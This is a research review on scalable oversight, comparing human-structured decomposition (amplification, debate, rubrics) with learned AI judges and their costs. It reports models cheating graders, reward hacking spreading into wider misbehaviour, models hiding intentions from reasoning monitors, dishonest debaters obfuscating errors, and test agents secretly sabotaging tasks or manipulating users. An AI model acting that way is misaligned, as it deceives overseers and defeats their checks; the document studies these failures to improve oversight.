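Most of these failures involve a measure that people could repair once they noticed the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider tasks where people may not notice the flaw. They call a task crisp if anyone can verify success and experts agree on it, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't say how. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is "systematically flawed".

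Sutton's speech and vision cases were tasks whose answers a computer can't check, yet general methods won there because people could supply reliable transcripts and labels. The defense of amplification therefore covers only those uncheckable tasks that people also judge badly.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about judging whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. In most sciences, later experiments correct mistaken judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and then Einstein's theory overturned the idea. A developer can't rely on later correction with a dangerous AI system, because a catastrophe might be what reveals the mistake.

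Combining evidence is hard too. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a system is scheming, then reads ten research papers, each twice as likely to report its result if the system is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of honesty rise to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would make the odds only 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming one in three. An assessor who understood every paper but wrongly treated them as independent would then underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of several hundred.

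Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of splitting up questions, including iterated amplification, can handle this. These methods assume that one person can judge each small question correctly and that the answers are easy to combine. But experts will disagree on some of the small questions, such as how much one experiment reveals about a different model. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true. So the second reply shows that some tasks lack a score, but it can't show that amplification provides a good one.

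### Judging is a capability too

A judge has to know a lot about transit to recognise a good transit plan. A critic can therefore argue that judging is a skill like any other, that search and learning will improve it as they improved chess programs, and that a judge built from questions and weightings chosen by humans will fall behind learned judges.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make much the same argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to rewards that come from an expert who decides in advance whether an action is good. Such "human prejudgement", they write, usually puts an impenetrable ceiling on performance, because the system can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They want grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results.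 They add that a system trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago would think about physics in Newtonian terms, and that physicists needed experiments to get further. The same worry applies to a tree of people who consult only one another.

Even if judgment is a capability, as the critic says, a learned judge needs its own training signal. A system that judges Go positions can learn from who wins, but one that judges transit plans has to wait ten years to see how each plan turns out. A system that judges the safety of a new AI system may not be able to learn from outcomes at all. Grounded rewards work where outcomes arrive soon, instruments can record them, and a bad one does little harm.

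Silver and Sutton also concede that people wouldn't seem able to steer a system that pursues a single signal. They suggest a neural network that turns a user's goal into a mixture of signals. "Improve my fitness" might become a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps, and the network would adjust the mixture according to how satisfied the user was. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning. But satisfaction is the proxy that Christiano and colleagues warned about. It works for fitness, where users can feel the difference, but much less well for a city's transit, where most of the people affected are not the user and the user may never learn what went wrong.

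Reward problems may also grow if AI moves in the direction Sutton wants. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of aligning AI, predicts that future systems will do open-ended learning on their own, from reward functions that developers write in code rather than ordinary language. It expects this to bring back failures that current language models mostly avoid. The essay doesn't support amplification either, since it argues that using AI to help supervise AI is unlikely to work on such systems.

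The critic is right about the factual part of what a judge does. In the 2018 paper's example, comparing two transit designs includes forecasting how many people will ride, estimating maintenance costs and finding the interest rate on the city's debt. The answers to these questions eventually become known, and there is good reason to expect learned forecasters to beat a procedure that people wrote. But the comparison also depends on how much the city should care about the distant future for its own sake. More computation can help predict what would follow from each answer, but it can't make one of them correct. Experiments are needed to determine whether learned judges beat structured ones at the factual part.

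### Better supervised but weaker

A critic could accept all this and still say that it makes no difference to what companies do. If outcome-based training produces a system that scores higher, customers will buy that one instead of the well-supervised system. A defender of amplification has a partial answer, because a score that comes from cheating is worth little to a customer. Someone who used GPT-5.6 Sol for a 200-hour project because of the 270-hour estimate would probably be disappointed. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fix measures that models exploit, and the fixes can be simple. Thaman cut cheating by 87.7% with changes such as putting the grader's files out of the model's reach, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

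Companies also accept some restrictions for the sake of oversight. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models on their written reasoning, because a model penalised for revealing bad intentions there may learn to hide them. METR adds that it might worry more if future models seemed better behaved, since they could have learned to evade detection.

The commercial incentive depends on someone catching the cheating, though. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when developers train a model to satisfy human reviewers, the errors that remain are those the reviewers are least likely to see. A customer then can't tell a sound transit plan from a persuasive one, and so has no reason to favour the system that produces sound plans. The critic's point is therefore strongest for the tasks that amplification is meant for. But the critic began by claiming that outcome-trained systems would be better,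 and is now claiming only that people would choose them. This also leaves open how much developers will pay for oversight.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

The most serious objection is that uncheckable tasks may not need a score of their own. A developer could train a model on mathematics, programming and other checkable work, and the general ability it gained might also make it good at transit plans. Language models already do many things that nobody trained them to do. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei as an example of this hope. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and one of the three people who proposed iterated amplification.

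Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test in *Where and What to Reward?*. They took a model with 4 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text and trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts. They varied the kind of prompt and the source of the reward, which was either a check against a known answer or a learned reward model that was trained on human preferences and had no access to correct answers. They tested each version on mathematics and on open-ended conversation, where another AI model judged which of two replies was better.

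| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500, % correct) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2, % won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many fields | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Learned reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many fields | Learned reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Conversation | Learned reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

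Training on questions with checkable answers improved conversation, but only up to a point. After practising only mathematics, a model went from winning 4.3% of conversation comparisons to 29.9%. Another model, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, won 30.3%. Further improvement needed a judge of the whole reply and prompts that left room for replies to differ. The gap remained in a model twice as large, which won 35.6% after training on mathematics with an answer check and 63.6% after training on conversation.

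Transfer from conversation to mathematics worked better. The model trained only on conversation scored within a point of the mathematics-trained model on ordinary problems and slightly below it on the hardest contest questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already have learned something about correct reasoning.

The experiment was limited to small models giving single replies without long reasoning, and a second AI judge ranked the models in the same order but put the gap at 10 to 13 points instead of 26 to 31. A larger problem is that conversation, though fuzzy, is fairly easy to supervise. Yin and colleagues could measure how well skill carried over because a usable judge of conversation existed. Where people judge badly, nobody can measure the transfer, so a developer who relies on it is trusting an unchecked result. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point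 about writing, attributing models' skill at it mainly to training on similar tasks with human feedback or the model's own criticism, not to practice on checkable problems.

They propose two ways to test transfer on harder tasks. Researchers could have laypeople supervise the model on work that only a specialist can judge, and use a specialist only to score the result. Or they could give the model research questions that scientists settled after its training data ended. If training on checkable tasks produced reliable judgment in these tests, the second reply would be much weaker.

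Bad habits may transfer along with skills. The Anthropic study found that cheating learned in coding environments could turn into wider misbehaviour, so a developer who relies on skills transferring from checkable tasks has to consider what else the model learned from them.

Other researchers try to make open-ended tasks checkable instead of hoping for transfer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns them into multiple-choice questions so that a program can mark the model's choice, though someone still has to decide which option is right. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes a growing use of rubrics, which list a task's requirements so that a judge can give partial credit. A rubric is also a decomposition, but it splits up the judgment of an answer and doesn't restrict how the model produces it.

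### Which tasks lack a score

How far the second reply holds depends on who or what can judge the results.

| Kind of task | Example | Possible source of a score | Does the reply hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result | A programming contest | The program, if the model can't tamper with it | No |
| People judge the result reliably | Transcribing speech, answering an everyday question | Human labels, or a model trained on them | Mostly not |
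| Good evidence arrives years later | Designing a transit system | Outcomes, very slowly, plus people's values | In part |
| People judge badly and can't safely wait for results | Deciding whether a new AI system is safe | None that people accept | Yes, but amplification hasn't been shown to supply one |

Step 3 of the argument holds for the first two kinds of task. Developers have a score, general methods will probably raise it fastest, and human decomposition should be judged by how well it finds answers. Step 3 does not hold for safety decisions, because there is no score to train on end to end. Transit design falls in between. Learned forecasters will take over the factual parts as data accumulate, but more data won't settle what the city should value.

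Tasks can also change category. Formal proof languages such as Lean let a computer check some of the mathematics that once needed expert graders. Long software projects seem to be moving the other way, since METR could no longer judge a model's ability by the number of tasks it passed. A developer who wants to train on week-long programming tasks will need some way to tell which successes are legitimate, and one option is to have people inspect the work in small pieces.

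## Do learned overseers beat human-structured ones?

Experiments only partly support the critic's claim that learned judges will overtake human-structured ones. Splitting a judgment into parts sometimes brings AI judges much closer to human experts and sometimes makes no difference. It can make a model's reasoning easier to trust while somewhat reducing accuracy. In one small test on detecting deception, it failed on every item.

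A learned judge is a model that reads a whole answer and reaches a verdict the way it learned to in training, with or without writing out its reasoning first. A human-structured judge follows steps that people designed, such as a checklist or a set of subquestions. In most of the experiments a language model carries out those steps, so the comparison is usually between two ways of using a learned model.

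### Checklists and overall scores

Developers long judged open-ended answers with a single score. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a shift toward rubrics, whose separate criteria are often yes-or-no checks. A grader who can't say how good a health plan is may easily say whether it accounts for the patient's allergy.

The most favourable result comes from *RubricsTree* (2026), which judges AI health assistants with a tree of yes-or-no criteria. Its developers compared the verdicts with those of six medical experts, using Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts the agreement two judges would reach by luck:

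κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The tree of criteria scored 0.787, while a system already in industrial use, which gave an overall score, scored 0.431. But the developers ran the comparison themselves, and the other system was a scoring method, not a judge trained on clinicians' ratings.

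Other results are less clear. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that separate criteria didn't consistently bring AI judges closer to human judges than an overall rubric did. It suggests that the result depends on how complex the criteria are and how the judge combines them. A judge can score every part correctly and still combine the scores with the wrong formula, like the person who scored transit designs by cost, coverage and risk but missed how the three interact.

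Judges can also disagree on small questions. *Autorubric* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge three research assistants on the same 931 criteria. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.532, which implies about 54% agreement by chance. They agreed most about the weakest assistant (kappa 0.654) and least about the top-ranked one (0.398). On the top-ranked assistant's core criteria, the most important ones, kappa was only 0.314.

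Clarifying the criteria until AI judges agree doesn't necessarily make the judges more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model split rubrics into 75 small criteria, find those on which five AI judges most often differed, and rewrite them without consulting any human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. The model could also hand a criterion over to a computer program, but it did so for none of the 75, so splitting these judgments into small pieces didn't turn them into tasks that a program could check.

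### Rubrics that a model revises

A fixed checklist has the weakness that Sutton describes, because it contains only what its authors thought of. A model can write criteria for each task instead, or improve a list that people began. *Prosa* (2026) describes a method of this kind called Recursive Rubric Decomposition. Each criterion is a function that takes a question and an answer and returns pass or fail. A program then repeats three operations on the list:

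1. It splits broad criteria into narrower ones.
2. It removes criteria that overlap or conflict.
3. It flags criteria that seem to point the wrong way, judging by the answers of a weaker reference model.

According to *Prosa*, the method's inventors found that the refined lists made judges more accurate and training on their verdicts more stable. *Prosa* borrowed the method's instructions for writing and applying criteria but not the refining loop, so it doesn't independently test that finding.

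Learned rubrics are a compromise between learned and human-structured judges. Computation finds the criteria, but people can still read the list and remove bad ones. The weakness of this compromise shows in the third operation, which relies on a weak model's behaviour to indicate which direction is an improvement. If the strong model's answers are worse than the weak model's in a way that neither the model nor the people who wrote the rubric have identified, the loop can't detect it.

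### Who taught the learned judge?

Comparing learned judges with structured ones doesn't cleanly test Sutton's claim, because learned judges usually learn from people. The reward model that did so well on conversation in the previous section, for example, was trained on human preferences. If such a judge beats a checklist, human knowledge still contributed to the result, through examples instead of rules. Rogers's loophole for training data applies to judging as much as to solving problems.

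Researchers often score a judge by how well it matches human raters, which also favours learned judges trained to predict such ratings. This test can't show that any judge is better than people. If raters consistently overrate confident answers, a judge that shares their mistake will score higher than one that doesn't.

Structured judges also have an unfair advantage, because a language model applies each criterion and a checklist that works well may owe much of its success to the model's training. A fair comparison would give both judges the same model and the same amount of computation, and test them against facts that no rater supplied. Lightman and colleagues came fairly close in mathematics, where human labels on individual steps helped a judge choose correct answers. But their problems had answer keys, and an overseer needs the least help with such problems.

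### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

An overseer may want to see a judge's or an assistant's reasoning as well as a correct verdict. Reading the reasoning helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. By 2023 researchers had found that models often kept their answer after someone cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and that a user's suggestion could sway the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

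Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting questions would help. Their main method, factored decomposition, works like a small version of the amplification step:

1. The model lists subquestions, some of which depend on the answers to others.
2. It answers the independent ones, each in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions.
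3. It fills those answers into the remaining subquestions, revises the list and repeats step 2 until it has what it needs.
4. It answers the original question with the help of all the subquestions and subanswers.

The researchers compared this with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and with a version in which the model wrote subquestions and answers in one continuous text. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model from the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

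| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a misleading cue | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Higher sensitivity suggests that the model was using the reasoning it wrote. Answering subquestions separately lowered accuracy by 4.2 points but cut the harm from misleading cues by about two thirds. Writing the subquestions in one text increased that harm, so the isolation seems to have mattered more than the question-and-answer format. A copy asked only how many members a band has doesn't see a user's hint about the original question, so the hint can't sway it.

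An overseer might gladly accept this loss of competitiveness, though the evidence is old and indirect. The tests show that the answer depends on the written steps, but they can't show that the steps include everything that influenced it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also wrote their 14 example questions by hand and repaired failures as they found them. Reasoning models have since learned to write long reasoning in a very different way, so the size of the trade-off may have changed.

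### The deception test

Shi and colleagues adapted their methods for helping people judge AI answers from an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tried "subtask delegation" on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. It passed subtasks rated below 0.8 to a person recruited online, then combined all the answers into a final one.

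| Task | People alone, correct | With subtasks, correct | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 45% | 55% | 48.6% |
| Questions about a long story (QuALITY) | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0% | 18.2% | 32.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50% | 8.3% | 21.2% |
| Is an assistant manipulating its user? (Hidden Agenda) | 57% | 0% | 4.0% |
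| Is an agent secretly sabotaging its task? (SHADE-Arena) | 17% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Is an assistant lying? (Web of Lies) | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |

The method helped most clearly on chains of facts. For example, to identify a politician from two events in the same year, one can look up each event separately and then combine the dates. People filled in the steps that the model was unsure of, and the combination beat both the people and GPT-5-mini, which scored 30% alone. The gain on long stories is less impressive than it looks, because the model answered nearly every subtask itself and the final score only matched its score without help. The gain on the hardest questions came from two correct answers.

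The method got every deception item wrong because the subtasks covered the topic of the conversation but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one case, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening, and GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 confidently, so the person received none of them. On the lying task, the model did check the false claim, but it asked people about sources and other possible motives, not whether the assistant was being deceptive.

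The detailed results show that accuracy on deception fell to zero, although the paper's introduction reports a change of zero points. Each deception set contributed at most ten items, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen. The cause is clearer, because Xu and colleagues read the subtasks and repeatedly found the same omission.

A supporter of amplification can fairly object that no human chose these splits. A person asked to judge whether an assistant was manipulating someone would presumably have kept that question in view. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against letting a model split tasks unsupervised than against human decomposition. It also shows why the choice of splits matters. Every subtask was sensible and most of the answers may have been right, so checking them one at a time might have turned up little to correct.

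The obvious fix is to remind the model of the purpose. Shi and colleagues did this by having the model state the overall objective first and explain how each subtask related to it. Accuracy across all of their tasks rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that Google's Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, and the share of unsafe AI agent plans that people recognised fell from 89.7% to 84.9%. This is probably because people mostly reviewed answers the model had already filled in, including 96% of the answers on one dataset. The study compared conditions without establishing causes, but the pattern is bad for oversight because a helper is least useful when it leads people to share the model's mistakes.

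### What people add to a learned judge

The same studies allow a rough comparison between people and a learned judge given extra computation. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, each question 20 times and took its most common answer. That answer was correct on 68.9% of the test questions, against 49.9% for the majority answer of people without help. The best rule for choosing between the model's answer and the people's reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This roughly fits the bitter lesson, although the people weren't specialists and the model may have seen some of the public test questions in training.

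One reason to keep people involved is that they and models make different errors, which average accuracy doesn't show. On Hidden Agenda, people were slightly more accurate than the model, at 83.3% to 81.7%, and their errors hardly overlapped. People noticed social tricks, such as an AI steering a conversation toward someone's email address, while the model noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. On a larger set of tasks, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's. A second learned judge therefore adds less new information than a person does, even when both are about as accurate.

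Always choosing correctly between people's answers and Sonnet's would have been right on 78.0% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 configurations, the best rules Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between sources scored on average 0.3 points below the better source alone. On the deception items in the earlier study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

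People also tend to defer to a system they expect to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always, then tested simple ways to help them. None helped overall, but reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. This suggests that an overseer benefits from seeing the case against the model's answer, an idea that debate builds on.

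### When every part looks fine

In a debate, the debaters break their arguments into claims, then argue about one claim, then about one part of that claim, and so on. Researchers hoped that an honest debater could always steer the debate to the flaw in a false argument, so that the judge would need to check only one small step.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that experiments with human debaters had undermined this hope. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error nobody could find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and their illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Efficient tests prove that it has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it has none can pick a number X and argue:

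1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

Both debaters know that at least one statement is false, but the honest debater can't identify it without factoring the number. Splitting the range of possible factors further only makes the search harder.

A debater can use a trick from logic to hide an error among many true claims. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of them is false, because "A implies F" is false if A is true and counts as true if A is false. The debater can then defend each assertion the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has less than a 1% chance of finding it.

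Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring argument would fool anyone in practice, because it looks so unlike an honest proof. They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments, where honest arguments also ran to dozens of steps and a judge often had to be 99% sure of a single step to reach the right verdict. They think the problem may also limit iterated amplification. A reply under their post explains that the equivalent there is a decomposition containing subquestions the model can't answer. Nobody can reliably tell a bad tree of that kind from a good one without expanding all of it.

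This gives the critic of human structure a better argument than the failed rubrics do. Experts often have good reason to be 90% sure of something but can't write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from years of examples, understood through concepts the layperson lacks. Sutton's remark that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex also applies to the overseer's evidence. Barnes and Christiano saw two possible solutions. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, and the other was to trust what models learn from data, which means relying on a learned judge after all.

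### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way to stop an obfuscated argument from winning, even though nobody finds its flaw. They give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely the claim in question is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
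3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability seems wrong, and the debate moves to that subclaim.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

At every stage the prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. In the last round the prover's reward is

reward = a × (h − p)

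where a is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", h is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if false, and p is the estimator's probability. Suppose an argument rests on ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a probability of 0.9 and add that they can't all be true. If the prover picks one and says "too low", the reward is 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise, which averages zero. A prover can profit from the later rounds only by knowing something that the estimator doesn't, and hiding a flaw from everyone provides no such knowledge.

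Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computation than the prover can hold down a dishonest prover's average reward in this way. For an honest prover to win, the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. Formally, if each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some fixed number ρ.

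Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. The majority disappears if a quarter of the favourable studies turn out to be flawed, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10, because a one-in-ten chance of error at each step could guarantee that one of them fails. The method may reject a correct argument because it is unstable. That is a safe way to fail, but a developer could lose many true answers that depend on long chains of reasoning.

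Deeper splitting also takes more computation. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) when the splitting goes d levels deep. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than this for training to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones, and the computation the estimator needs grows with the square of the precision. That computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.

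The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The result is a proof about idealised debaters, not an experiment with trained models. People set the rules and judge the last small claim, while the prover learns which splits work, so the method fits the bitter lesson better than a human-written split does. But the theorem assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim, so it offers little help when an expert's well-founded confidence can't be broken into checkable parts.

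### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions need more expertise than any one person has and don't divide into subquestions that separate people could answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) divide the possible answers among specialists instead. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's illness may still be sure it isn't heart disease.

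The method works on multiple-choice questions with K options, each of which belongs to one specialist. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" supplies the answer. A "no" supplies a weaker label that rules out one option. The developer can then estimate the AI system's accuracy from the weak labels alone:

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

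where q is the share of questions on which the system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The correction is necessary because a wrong answer often avoids that option too. If there are four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Weak labels are less informative, so the developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of an estimate from n ordinary labels takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) weak ones, where K is the number of answer options and A is the system's true accuracy. For a system that is 70% accurate, 100 ordinary labels are worth about 386 weak ones with four options and about 1,243 with ten. Weak labels may still be worthwhile if nobody can supply the ordinary ones. The researchers also used the estimate as a training signal to search for better AI agent designs, and report that performance improved.

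In this approach, human experts judge answers but don't prescribe how to reach them, so the system can use any method that works. But the approach needs a list of options that match the specialists' fields, as diseases match branches of medicine. Rival transit designs don't divide among specialists this way, because each involves engineering, finance and politics. The question of whether an AI system is safe has only two options, and a specialist who could rule one out would already know the answer.

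## Does the cost of human decomposition grow or shrink with scale?

Step 5 of the argument is that developers won't accept a large competitiveness penalty. One can write that penalty as a multiplier on computation:

k = (compute that amplification needs to reach a given performance) ÷ (compute that the best unrestricted method needs to reach it)

If the multiplier k is 1, the safer method needs no extra computation. In the 2018 toy tasks, k was about 2. It doesn't include the time of the people who split the questions, which a developer would have to count separately. Under the ceiling version of the argument, k has no finite value, because no amount of computation would bring amplification up to the same performance.

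In these terms, Sutton expects k to start below 1 and keep rising, so its trend matters more than its value at any one scale.

### From a multiplier to months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute used to train large language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. If developers have equal compute budgets that grow at that rate, one that needs k times as much compute as its rivals reaches any given level of performance ln k ÷ ln 5 years after them.

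| Penalty k | Delay if compute grows 5 times a year | Delay if compute grows 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 10 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 40 months |

A constant compute penalty causes a constant delay. A developer six months ahead of its rivals could use twice the compute and stay ahead, which is roughly what Hubinger means by "training competitive", but it would lose its lead if it needed ten times the compute. If growth in compute slowed, the same penalty would cause a longer delay.

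Now suppose that k grows as S^0.1, where S is the factor by which training compute has increased since the two methods were level. After a millionfold increase, k is 10^0.6, or about 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes about eight and a half years, so the developer who uses amplification falls behind by a little over one month each year. With k = S^0.5, the developer falls behind by six months each year. That method would need less compute than one with a constant k of 10 until training compute had grown a hundredfold, which takes just under three years, and more after that.

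### What could push the penalty up or down

One reason to expect the cost to grow is that people may run out of tasks they can split. A weak model has to learn many skills that someone can explain in steps, but a stronger model may gain most from skills that nobody can describe. Splitting tasks that depend on those skills would add work without improving the answers much. Longer tasks also need longer chains of subquestions, and a mistake anywhere in the chain can spoil the result. Each copy of the model has only what the others wrote to it, so a team loses information that a single model would have kept.

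Other effects work in the opposite direction. As X improves, its answers to subquestions become more reliable, so H can build longer arguments out of them. The stand-in H' needs a limited number of human examples, so their cost becomes a smaller share of the budget as it grows. If the examples cost $10 million, they add 10% to a training run of $100 million and 1% to a run of $1 billion. Some tasks are also so long that even the unrestricted developer has to split them, and there the penalty is only the difference between a human split and the best learned one.

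Nobody knows the relative sizes of these effects, so we can't predict their combined result. Researchers have measured several of them separately, mostly in systems that split up work while answering and don't train on the results.

### Errors that add up, and votes that remove them

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99^100). For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

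Voting makes a long run more likely to succeed. If the model attempts each step three times and takes the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two attempts are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. All 100 steps then succeed 97% of the time, for three times the computation. With 1,000 steps, three attempts per step give a 74% chance of a perfect run and five give 99%. The number of attempts needed per step grows much more slowly than the number of steps.

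Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a far longer chain. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier researchers had found that leading models rarely get past five or six disks when they write out the whole solution themselves. Meyerson and colleagues built a system that works differently:

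1. Each call to the model makes a single move. The model receives the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions.
2. The system collects answers until one of them leads every other by three votes.
3. It discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because a model that produces them has often become confused.

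The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do long reasoning, and made every move correctly.

If p is the chance that one answer is right, and the system waits for a lead of d votes, the chance that it settles on the right move is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If each vote is correct 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a million moves all come out right about 34% of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises that to about 99% and takes roughly one more vote per move. The total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s, where s is the number of steps, so each step costs only slightly more in a very long task than in a short one.

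Giving each call more steps costs much more, because two samples then agree only if they match at every step. With m steps per call, the cost rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1). At a 1% error rate per step, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000. In this setting the extra cost of not splitting grows with the length of the task, which is the opposite of what the critic of amplification expects.

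The setting strongly favours splitting, though. The researchers defined the steps and supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a model can follow a plan, not whether anyone can find one. A short computer program also solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat finding good ways to split a task as an open problem.

Voting also requires errors that differ from one attempt to the next. In a check on 10,000 moves, two runs of GPT-4.1 mini never failed on the same move, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting. Shared errors would be a bigger problem for amplification. If H overlooks one of the costs of a transit design, a good imitation of H will overlook it in every attempt, so voting won't catch the mistake.

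### When several agents beat one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of split and unsplit work. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and instructions throughout. A model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team: agents that never communicated, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, or a hybrid of the last two. Each team shared a budget equal to the single agent's. The table shows the average success rate of the single agent and the best and worst teams.

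| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

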